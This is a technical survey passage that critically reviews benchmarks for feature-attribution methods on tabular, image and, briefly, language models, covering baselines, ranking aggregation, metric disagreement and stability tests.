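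The synthetic dataset could have provided ground-truth explanations for the network. Its rows form ten well-separated clusters, and a different set of weights determines the label in each. A single logistic regression cannot represent all ten sets, and it reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the network. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model for such data must rely on the intended features, but there is no evidence that the network, at 90.3% accuracy, is that model. They report scores against a ground truth only for logistic regression.

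### What zero means in a table

A black image can plausibly represent missing information, but the meaning of zero in a table depends on how the columns are scaled. Agarwal and colleagues scaled each feature from its minimum to its maximum, so a reference of zero describes someone with the lowest value in every column. If they had standardised the features to a mean of zero, the same reference would have described an average person. In a column that codes categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is just one of the categories.

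Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested how much the choice matters. They used five datasets with 11 to 561 features and six kinds of reference input:

- a constant, such as zero
- the average of a sample of training rows
- the row itself with Gaussian noise added
- a blurred copy of the row
- random values drawn uniformly from each feature's range
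- the training row furthest from the one being explained

They ran Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on a network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP on a support vector machine, another type of classifier. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and recorded how far the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell.

No reference was best in every case. The first four often did well, while the uniform and most-distant references often failed to beat a random one. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better when they are closer to the data distribution. Uniform values can form combinations that never occur, and the most distant row may be an outlier.

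Haug and colleagues got a good result for zero after standardising the continuous features, which made zero their mean and close to the average of the training sample. This result doesn't support using zero on min-max scaled columns.

Haug and colleagues kept the network shallow because deeper ones tend to absorb noise in the input, so the size of the effect may differ in larger networks. KernelSHAP also did worse on the datasets with 100 and 561 features. They attribute this to taking too few samples, but KernelSHAP was also the only method explaining the support vector machine, so its gap from the other methods could come from either the sampling or the model.

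### Trees and the methods they exclude

Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, are among the most common models for tabular data. Gradient-based methods do not work on them. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when salary is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. For a salary of 3, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would add up slopes of zero and give salary no credit, although salary raised the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion, replacing the salary with zero, would give it a credit of 1.

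*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) benchmarks attribution methods on about 50 regression and classification datasets. The software supports linear and logistic regression, but the published results cover only XGBoost and a neural network with three layers of 128 neurons. Six methods were compared on the network. On XGBoost, only the three that do not need gradients were compared. The table shows results for one metric on Diamonds, a regression dataset with nine features. The metric sets random groups of features to zero and correlates the change in the model's output with the group's total attribution score.

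| Method | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | Needs gradients |
| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | Needs gradients |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.837 |
| Plain gradient | 0.302 | Needs gradients |

The three methods tested on both models ranked in the same order on each. The gap between Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP is probably due to estimation error, as in Lee and colleagues' tests on hand-built networks.

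Sithakoul and colleagues counted how often each method ranked first across all the datasets. On the neural networks, Shapley sampling ranked first on more than 59% of the datasets for each of four faithfulness metrics, and no other method did so on more than 12%. Shapley sampling also ranked first most often on XGBoost. All four metrics replace features with zero, which favors a Shapley method that also fills absent features with zero.

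A fifth metric, infidelity, uses noise instead. It adds a random perturbation $I$ to the input and compares the change in output with the change that the scores $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{T}\phi - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For a weighted sum, $f(x)-f(x-I)=I^Tw$, so the error is zero when the scores equal the weights. The plain gradient ranked first most often here, on 45% of the datasets with networks. Han and colleagues had found the same division between zeros and noise on two datasets, and it evidently holds on many more.

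The percentages for networks and trees are not comparable, because six methods were compared on networks and only three on trees. A method picked at random would rank first 17% of the time among six and 33% among three. On a test of stability under small changes to the input, Shapley sampling's share of first places rose from 38% on networks to 62% on XGBoost. The plain gradient ranked first in 52% of the network comparisons but cannot be used on trees, so Shapley sampling's share could have risen without the method becoming more stable. A fairer comparison would rank only the three shared methods on both models and report the gradient-based methods separately.

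Other methods, such as TreeSHAP, work only on trees. TreeSHAP also avoids the sampling error of KernelSHAP. If one study uses TreeSHAP on a tree ensemble and another uses KernelSHAP on a network, their "SHAP" scores may differ because of the algorithm rather than the model.

For regression tasks, Sithakoul and colleagues also took the absolute values of the attributions and, on several metrics, of the changes in output. This can penalise correct attributions. For the function $a-b$ at (1, 1), the exact contributions are 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, but replacing both features with zero leaves the output unchanged.

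### A regression benchmark built on past cases

Case-based reasoning predicts an outcome from similar cases in the past. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, used it to create a reference explanation for a model that predicts flight delays. They trained XGBoost on synthetic flights, then took its importance weight $\omega_j$ for each feature. The case-based model finds the three most similar flights, using these weights to measure similarity, and averages their delays to get a prediction $\hat y$. The reference explanation divides that prediction among the features:

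$$\phi_j = \gamma\,x_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\hat y}{\sum_k x_k\omega_k}$$

SHAP (computed with TreeSHAP) matched the reference ranking slightly better than LIME, with average scores of 0.852 and 0.844, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The standard deviation across flights was about 0.04 for both.

This small lead is weak evidence of which method explains XGBoost better, because the reference explanation ignores how the trees reached a prediction. If two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 1 and 3, and the predicted delay is 9 minutes, then $\gamma=5$ and the scores are 3 and 6. These scores would be the same whether the trees added the features, multiplied them or used one as a switch for the other. Importance weights also have no sign, so the formula cannot show that one feature lengthened a delay while another with a positive value shortened it.

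Islam and colleagues defend the reference by showing that the case-based model and XGBoost predict almost equally well, with mean errors of 0.167 and 0.152. But models with similar errors can rely on different features, and the synthetic data make this more likely. Each flight's delay is a random value from its cluster's range, so any features that identify the cluster are enough for a good prediction.

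SHAP led LIME more clearly in a further test that did not use the reference explanation. Islam and colleagues multiplied one feature at a time by factors of two to six and measured how far XGBoost's prediction moved. Across all flights, changes to SHAP's top five features moved the prediction by 27.0% on average, and changes to its bottom five moved it by 16.0%. The figures for LIME were 20.8% and 18.2%. Within five of the six clusters, however, the difference between the top-five and bottom-five effects was similar for both methods, to within about 1.2 percentage points, and in the sixth it was larger for LIME. SHAP's advantage came mainly from combining the rankings across clusters.

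### Correlated features

With synthetic tables, researchers can vary how strongly features are correlated. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) released the XAI-Bench library for this purpose. The library draws features from known distributions, so it can calculate exactly the expected value of a missing feature given the others. One of its metrics replaces each feature in turn with this expected value and correlates the size of the change in the model's output with the attributions.

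On a neural network trained on linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. Scores generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME lost up to 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training rows that a tree ensemble treats as similar, was more stable on two kinds of nonlinear data.

Alkhonini and Fkih (July 2026) compared five methods using XAI-Bench and reported that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Scores also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME.

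Part of the correlation effect may come from the answer key. Take $2a+3b$ at (2, 1), where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the expected value of a missing feature is 0, and removing $a$ or $b$ changes the output by 4 or 3. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the expected value of $a$ given $b=1$ is 0.9, and that of $b$ given $a=2$ is 1.8. The changes are now

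$$|2(2-0.9)| = 2.2, \qquad |3(1-1.8)| = 2.4$$

The key now ranks $b$ first, although the model and the input are the same. Gradient times input scores lower, even though it still gives (4, 3), which correctly describes how this model calculates its output. XAI-Bench can also fill in missing features as if they were independent, and running both versions would show how much of the drop in score comes from the key.

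Another objection to XAI-Bench, from Agarwal and colleagues, is that a model trained on correlated features may not follow the rule behind the data. This is a fair objection to answer keys derived from the data, but XAI-Bench calculates its metrics from the trained model's outputs.

Its metrics also rank methods differently. Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree on a synthetic copy of a wine-quality dataset and tested SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for feature correlations. SHAPR came first when scored against the conditional Shapley value, which it is designed to estimate, with a correlation of 0.945. Under ROAR, the test that retrains the model, it came last with 0.549, below random scores at 0.698. MAPLE came first under ROAR with 0.818 but scored only 0.034 on the metric that replaces single features.

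Alkhonini and Fkih found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features. They also recommend repeating each evaluation with several random seeds.

### From linear to nonlinear models

If the more sophisticated methods do better because of nonlinearity, their lead over simple ones should be larger on a neural network than on a logistic regression. The second group of scores in *OpenXAI* allows a rough check, because they can be computed without the model's coefficients. The test adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the features that a method ranks highest and measures the average change in the predicted probability, where a larger change is better.

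| Method | Pima, logistic regression | Pima, network | Framingham, logistic regression | Framingham, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| Integrated Gradients, without multiplication | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| LIME, with noise | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| Gradient times input | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
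| SHAP | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.047 |

The plain gradient ranked first or tied for first on both the logistic regressions and the neural networks. SHAP tied with gradient times input on the logistic regressions, as expected because the two methods are equivalent on linear models, but did worse than it on the networks.

This is weak evidence against the claim, because the test favours slopes. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ alters a set $S$ of features in a weighted sum, the average size of the change in output is

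$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2}$$

The best ranking therefore puts the largest weights first, regardless of the values in the row. The noise is also small, so it reveals little about how a network behaves between a distant reference and the input, where Integrated Gradients should have an advantage over the plain gradient.

The networks may not have been very nonlinear either. On five of the eight datasets, including Framingham, their accuracy was within two percentage points of the logistic regression's. A strongly nonlinear network could also have accuracy that close, and Agarwal and colleagues did not measure nonlinearity directly.

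One ranking clearly changed between models. On a stability test with the Framingham data, LIME and SHAP did better than random scores for the logistic regression but much worse than random scores for the neural network. The test divides by the size of the explanation and averages over rows, so a few rows where the network's output barely changes with its inputs could cause this. Both methods still did better than random scores for the Pima network.

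Liu and colleagues ran the same methods on a linear regression, a decision tree and a neural network, all trained on the same kind of stepped data. SHAP, SHAPR and LIME each scored about the same on all three models, while MAPLE did much worse on the tree. They did not test any gradient-based methods, such as gradient times input.

In *BEExAI*, Shapley sampling beat the plain gradient by 0.884 to 0.302 on the Diamonds network. But Shapley sampling measures contributions and the gradient measures slopes, so a gap between them can appear on a linear model too. The result may therefore support the claim less strongly than it seems to.

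The gap between the Shapley value and gradient times input would be more informative, because it is zero on a weighted sum when both use a baseline of zero. Katakam's tests on synthetic tables include that comparison, and SHAP's lead did not grow steadily as the rule became more nonlinear. So the results for real tables give the claim little support, though they don't refute it. Sithakoul and colleagues left gradient times input out of their published results to limit the scope, but their software includes it along with the linear models, so they could run the comparison on the same datasets.

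## Comparisons on image models across architectures and datasets

Most published comparisons of attribution methods for images cover only one or two networks, often a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Anyone who chooses a method from such a comparison assumes that the ranking also holds for their own network and images. Two studies from 2024 tested this assumption. Duan and colleagues found that rankings often change with the network and the dataset, while Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found that rankings mostly carry over.

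### Two answers to the same question

Duan and colleagues compared eight methods in their benchmark, Meta-Rank: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation) and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets of remote-sensing images, dishes, scenes and the general photographs of ImageNet. They did not test every network on every dataset, which left 13 pairs. For each pair they removed pixels in two orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

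They then took three networks on each of three datasets and calculated the rank correlations between cases, counting anything above 0.8 as strong. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset were strong, both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on the food photographs. With highest-first removal on ImageNet, for example, LRP came last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Of 18 comparisons between datasets for the same network, 5 were strong. None of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders was strong.

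ROAD, which fills gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, did not produce a strong correlation between any two rankings in the four cases where Duan and colleagues tried it. In these cases, they tested each of two networks on a different dataset, so the effect of the network cannot be separated from that of the dataset.

Random measurement error is unlikely to explain all of this. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training, and the rankings were nearly the same on all four copies. Copies from one training run have much in common, so comparing networks trained from different random starting weights would be a stronger check.

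LATEC, a far larger benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers 14 attribution methods and three methods that use a transformer's attention weights directly. Eleven of its 20 metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes in the input, and three measure how simple a map is. The inputs are ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space. For each type of input, LATEC uses three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer.

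Klein and colleagues report minimal differences between datasets and between networks for the same type of input, with Grad-CAM, two of its variants and LRP as the main exceptions. However, rankings changed considerably between types of input. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of the 17 methods tested on images and the best of the 14 tested on point clouds.

### From many rankings to one

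Both studies also produce a single overall ranking, but they do it in different ways.

Duan and colleagues count victories. Let $P_{pq}$ be the share of the 26 cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$. Each method gets a score $\kappa$ such that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds of winning:

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

With natural logarithms, winning 20 of the 26 cases gives log-odds of $\log(20/6)=1.20$, and winning 13 gives zero. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are more equations than scores and usually no exact solution. A least-squares fit gives each method a score based on its average log-odds against the others. The log-odds become infinite if one method wins every case, so they need a cap. They also don't reflect the size of each win.

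Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. The plain gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation scored slightly below zero, Guided Grad-CAM scored −0.97 and deconvolution −3.97. The gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to Gradient times input beating Integrated Gradients in about 14 or 15 of the 26 cases, which is close to a tie.

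The three leading methods all multiply by a feature's value or by its distance from a reference input, which suits a test that blanks out pixels. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that removing pixels introduces a bias, but expect a diverse set of cases to cancel out more of it. That works only if the bias varies between cases, but all 26 remove pixels by the same procedure, so any advantage it gives one group of methods could persist throughout.

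Klein and colleagues average the metric scores before they rank the methods:

1. They rescale the scores of each metric.
2. For each combination of method, metric, dataset and network, they take the median score over 50 inputs.
3. They average these medians over the three datasets and three networks for one type of input.
4. They rank the methods on each metric by this average.
5. They average each method's ranks over the metrics, and report the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement.

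Averaging before ranking lets one large win outweigh several small losses. Suppose two methods get these scores on three networks:

| Method | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Method A has the higher average, but B does better on two of the three networks. An average doesn't show that the ranking of methods differs between networks, so LATEC's main ranking can't be used to tell whether results carry over. Klein and colleagues base their claim about this on separate rankings for each dataset and type of network.

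Those separate rankings have important differences from the main one. The table ranks methods by faithfulness on images, and a rank ending in .5 means a tie. The middle column covers 14 methods and the other two cover 17 because the attention methods run only on transformers.

| Method | All networks, scores averaged first | Convolutional networks only | Transformers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 | 2 | 3 |
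| Expected Gradients | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 9.5 |

Integrated Gradients ranks above gradient times input on both convolutional networks and transformers, but below it in the combined ranking. The same reversal occurs on the medical scans. Averaging the separate ranks could not produce this result, so the likely cause is that step 3 averages scores instead. Whether Integrated Gradients beats the simpler method in this benchmark therefore depends on whether averaging comes before or after ranking.

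Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. In their main table, it ranks second for faithfulness and first for robustness on images, and fourth and second on medical scans. On point clouds it ranks eighth of 14 on both criteria, so the recommendation fits images and medical scans much better than point clouds.

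### The standard for agreement

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from what each counts as agreement. Duan and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 is demanding, since the rank correlation falls to 0.76 if just one of eight methods moves by four places and the rest keep their order. Klein and colleagues set no threshold for calling differences minimal.

LATEC's results look very different under Meta-Rank's 0.8 threshold for a strong correlation. For faithfulness on images, the correlation between LATEC's published ranks for convolutional networks and transformers is about 0.72 over the 14 methods that run on both. Between datasets, the rank correlation is about 0.46 for ImageNet and retinal scans, 0.64 for ImageNet and remote-sensing images, and 0.60 for retinal scans and remote-sensing images. The dataset figures are approximate because Klein and colleagues rounded the average ranks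 to whole numbers, but all four correlations are below the threshold.

The choice of methods makes LATEC's agreement look better than it is. LIME and KernelSHAP rank near the bottom on both types of network, and without them the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.58. They rank low partly because Klein and colleagues gave each of them only ten altered copies of an image to estimate the importance of roughly 200 patches, which is far too few. A method run this way will rank low almost everywhere, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between the better methods.

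Meta-Rank also includes deconvolution, a method that predictably performs poorly, but still reports low correlations. The range of methods therefore helps explain the agreement in LATEC but not the disagreement in Meta-Rank.

Transformers can't explain the conflict either. Duan and colleagues left them out of Meta-Rank because most attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks, yet Meta-Rank still found large changes in rankings among convolutional networks. If transformers were the main source of disagreement, its rankings should have been more consistent than those in LATEC, which includes transformers.

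### Convolutional networks, transformers and training

Some methods behave differently on transformers. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used ImageNet and ten medical datasets, and explained only correct predictions. Unlike Klein and colleagues, they ranked the methods separately for each metric, dataset and network before averaging.

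The table gives the overall ranks of seven methods. The ranks that Kowsar and colleagues published skip some numbers and go up to 12, although their study included 11 methods.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |
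| Integrated Gradients along random directions | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation is 0.35 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.58 between ResNet-50 and CLIP, and 0.42 between ViT-Base and CLIP. Without SmoothGrad, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base rises to 0.68. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies cleans up the gradients of a convolutional network but harms those of a transformer, where the spatial signal is already coherent. They did not test this explanation.

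The rankings also varied with the type of image. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans. The plain gradient and a version of Integrated Gradients that blurs the image tied for first place on CT scans, with an average rank of 4.83.

#### How much of the difference is noise

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient should produce the same map on the standard ViT and CLIP networks, because the methods differ only at ReLU units and these networks use a smoother unit instead. In the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, their insertion, deletion and localisation scores on ImageNet are identical for both transformers. In the main paper, however, their average ranks for CLIP on ImageNet are 5.83 and 7.50, a gap that gives an unintended measure of the study's noise.

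A difference of one or two in average rank on a single dataset may therefore not reflect a real difference between methods. Some of the recommendations rest on much smaller gaps. For example, Grad-CAM is recommended over occlusion for explaining CLIP on CT scans, with average ranks of 4.22 and 4.44. Averages over all 11 datasets are more reliable, but on ResNet-50 the top four methods are within about 0.8 of each other. Two results are harder to dismiss. SmoothGrad's average rank worsens from 4.6 on ResNet-50 to 6.9 on ViT-Base, and Grad-CAM leads on ViT-Base with an average rank of 3.5, compared with 5.1 for the next method.

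The results for individual datasets have other problems. The six metrics include two measures of localisation, one based on the network's confidence and the other on whether its classification is correct. The supplement lists identical values for both in every row, so one measure seems to count twice. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main paper ranks Grad-CAM first, but the supplement ranks it second. Grad-CAM would be joint fourth if the repeated measure counted only once.

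Two of the medical datasets are also unsuitable for testing explanations of ResNet-50, because the network assigned every test image in them to the same class. Every method then scored exactly 0.5 on both localisation measures.

Kowsar and colleagues describe ViT-Base and CLIP as sharing one architecture, so they attribute the differences between them to how the networks were trained. But according to the supplement, the ImageNet version of ViT-Base divides an image into patches 16 pixels wide, while CLIP uses patches 32 pixels wide. The training data also differ. Isolating the effect of the training objective would require training one architecture on the same images with each objective.

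#### More architectures

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer, and also concluded that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over. Grad-CAM and related methods were best at placing credit inside a box around the object on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. This test measures whether a map covers the object, so it would give a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the background.

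LRP's rank may change partly because Klein and colleagues used different rules for convolutional networks than for transformers, where the usual rules do not keep total relevance constant. They also suggest that a transformer's last layer may encode different information from the last convolutional layer, which would affect every method that computes its map from that layer.

The best attribution method can differ even between networks from the same family. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on nine image networks, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five metrics. With the metrics combined, Grad-CAM was the best of three methods on ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients was the best on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which have the same basic design with more layers. On all four vision transformers, the best was a version of Bidirectional Explanations, a method for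 transformers that three of the benchmark's authors had helped develop.

The network also affects how good explanations are. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* reports that certain design choices improve the scores of many attribution methods at once, although higher scores tend to come with lower accuracy. Networks designed to be explainable score much higher than standard ones. Someone free to choose the network may therefore gain more from that choice than from switching attribution methods.

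### One metric or many

Meta-Rank judges each case by one removal test, while LATEC averages the ranks from 11 faithfulness metrics. This difference matters because the metrics disagree. On ResNet-50, a method's rank had an average standard deviation of 3.35 places across the faithfulness metrics, compared with about 4 if the 14 methods were ranked at random.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, this was true in only 44% of the combinations of method, dataset and network. It was true for Expected Gradients in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and for occlusion in none.

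Occlusion's results show why the metrics rank methods differently. It came third of 17 on a metric that removes whole patches and sixteenth on one that removes small groups of pixels. Occlusion works by covering large patches, so the first metric nearly repeats its calculation, while the second requires finer detail than its maps contain. LRP Attention, which weights a transformer's attention by relevance, came first on three metrics, including ROAD, and last on another.

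Metrics with similar procedures tended to agree, so a study with three versions of pixel removal could report consistent results because it ran almost the same test three times. However, ROAD's rankings correlated negatively with those of the ordinary pixel-removal tests it was meant to improve.

Adding more metrics doesn't always improve a comparison, because some of them may not work. The sufficiency metric checks whether images with similar attribution maps get the same predicted class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and LATEC scores only 50 images, so few of the images share a class. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is unsuitable for such datasets, but it is still one of the 11 metrics.

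LATEC also discards negative attributions so that methods producing only positive scores can be compared fairly with the rest. This may disadvantage methods that also produce negative scores. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* found that the sign of an attribution matters more than researchers had assumed, and that Integrated Gradients can outperform both perturbation methods and the Grad-CAM family.

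Averaging many metrics probably explains some of the remaining conflict between LATEC and Meta-Rank. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so average ranks should change less from network to network than ranks on a single test. But a stable average doesn't show that any one metric gives stable rankings. Klein and colleagues published all 378,000 scores, so someone could check this by comparing networks one metric at a time.

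Averaging several metrics does not guarantee a stable ranking of methods. In Kowsar and colleagues' supplement, Grad-CAM ranks best of 11 methods on insertion and worst on deletion for the same ResNet-50 and the same ImageNet photographs. Its average rank falls between these extremes and would change a lot with a different mix of metrics.

Some metrics hardly distinguish the methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports this for faithfulness correlation, a test that removes random groups of pixels. If the scores are nearly equal, small errors decide the ranking, so it is unlikely to hold on another network.

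The available evidence suggests that very poor attribution methods often stay near the bottom of rankings, but the order of the better ones can change with the network, the dataset or the test. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* also found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on others.

### Random maps as a control

A ranking shows which method did best, but a study needs an uninformed baseline to show whether any of them did well. Of the four benchmarks in the table below, only M4 has one.

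| Benchmark | Methods | Networks | Image data | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 6 convolutional | 4 datasets | No |
| Klein and colleagues | 14, plus 3 for transformers | 2 convolutional, 1 transformer | 3 datasets, plus scans and point clouds | No |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | 1 convolutional, 2 transformers | 11 datasets | No |
| Li and colleagues | 3 on convolutional networks, 5 on transformers | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers | ImageNet | Yes, on ResNet-50 |

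Kowsar and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients along random directions as a lower bound, but the method still uses the network's gradients, so it is not an uninformed baseline.

Li and colleagues' results on ResNet-50 include a random map for comparison. The first column gives the average drop in predicted probability as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. The second gives the area between the curves for the two removal orders, which is the same idea as the symmetric relevance gain. The third measures how well the map finds patches that Li and colleagues painted onto the images and that the network had to rely on. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

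| Map | Highest first | Area between the two orders | Painted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.998 |

The first row shows that Grad-CAM's 0.628 in the highest-first test is barely above random, probably because scattered missing pixels disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are. Using the area between the curves removes most of this effect, and Grad-CAM comes first on that measure. The painted-patch test clearly separates the random map from the three real methods but cannot rank those three, because they all get nearly perfect scores.

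Another metric in M4 would fail to detect some maps that do not depend on the network. It averages the maps that one method produces for the same image on nine networks, then measures how closely each map matches that average. An edge filter returns the same map for all nine, so it would get a perfect score. The metric also assumes that good networks rely on the same parts of an image. If they rely on different parts, a faithful method would produce different maps and score lower.

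A random control would have been especially useful for LATEC's results on point clouds, where LIME ranked first for faithfulness. LIME had to estimate the importance of 1,024 points from only ten altered copies of each object, which is too few to determine each point's effect. Either the faithfulness metrics measure something other than faithfulness on this type of data, or the other methods do so badly that a very rough estimate can beat them. Scores for random maps would help to distinguish between these explanations.

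### Stability when the prediction does not change

A common way to rank attribution methods by robustness is to alter an image slightly and measure how much the attribution map changes. But if the alteration changes the predicted class, a faithful map should change too, because it now explains a different prediction.

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compare the attribution maps for an image and its altered copy only if the network predicts the same class for both. They tested four methods on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The five alterations were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression.

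The overall score is the average of three parts:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{3}\left(S+\frac{\rho+1}{2}+J\right)$$

$S$ is the structural similarity of the two maps and $\rho$ is their rank correlation. $J$ is the overlap between their 100 highest-scoring values, calculated as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The results for ImageNet are below, with the rank correlations converted back to the usual scale from −1 to 1.

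| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP estimates Expected Gradients by random sampling, but its only reference here was all zeros, so its similarity to Integrated Gradients is expected. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for all 12 pairs of network and dataset. The four methods ranked in the same order on every dataset, so the ranking carried over well, at least for this measure. The gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients was about twice the largest difference between networks for any one method.

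The conversion matters for reading the other rows. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a rank agreement of 0.603 for Integrated Gradients, which is weaker than it looks because 0.5 on their scale means that the two orders are unrelated.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from how the test handles movement in the image. If a photograph of a cat is rotated by 15 degrees, a good map should rotate with it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps from before and after the rotation pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so they count this correct change as instability. This lowers the score of a coarse, smooth map like Grad-CAM's less than that of a detailed one. Realigning the maps first would remove the problem.

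They make a sound case for discarding changed predictions, but it is unclear how many they discarded because two of their tables conflict. The first gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after each alteration, and the second gives the average share for each dataset. The highest shares in the first table for each of the five alterations, across all networks and datasets, average 41%. If that table is correct, no dataset's average can exceed 41%, but the second table gives 63% for ImageNet.

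The agreement between datasets is also less impressive than it seems. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though the dataset has ten different classes. For COCO, they received a new output layer but no training on the dataset. Many of the maps therefore explained predictions that meant little, yet the methods ranked in the same order. This suggests that the scores depend more on the form of the maps than on what the networks had learned about these images.

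Other stability tests rank the methods differently. In Kowsar and colleagues' supplement, Grad-CAM ranks tenth of 11 methods for sensitivity to small input changes with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, well behind Integrated Gradients. That test measures the largest change in the map within a small neighbourhood of the input, while Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar average over larger, fixed alterations.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that stability does not imply faithfulness, but their benchmark has no uninformed baseline to show how much the two can differ. A map with the same bright spot in the centre of every image would score a perfect 1 for stability, compared with 0.722 for Grad-CAM.

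## Comparisons on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A written answer has no score like the one an image classifier gives each class, so researchers must choose a number to represent the answer before they can compare attribution methods. They must also decide how to remove a word from a sentence.

### What to explain and how to remove a word

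Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain the probability that the model would write the same response $R$ again, given the context $C$ and the query $Q$:

$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_t p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

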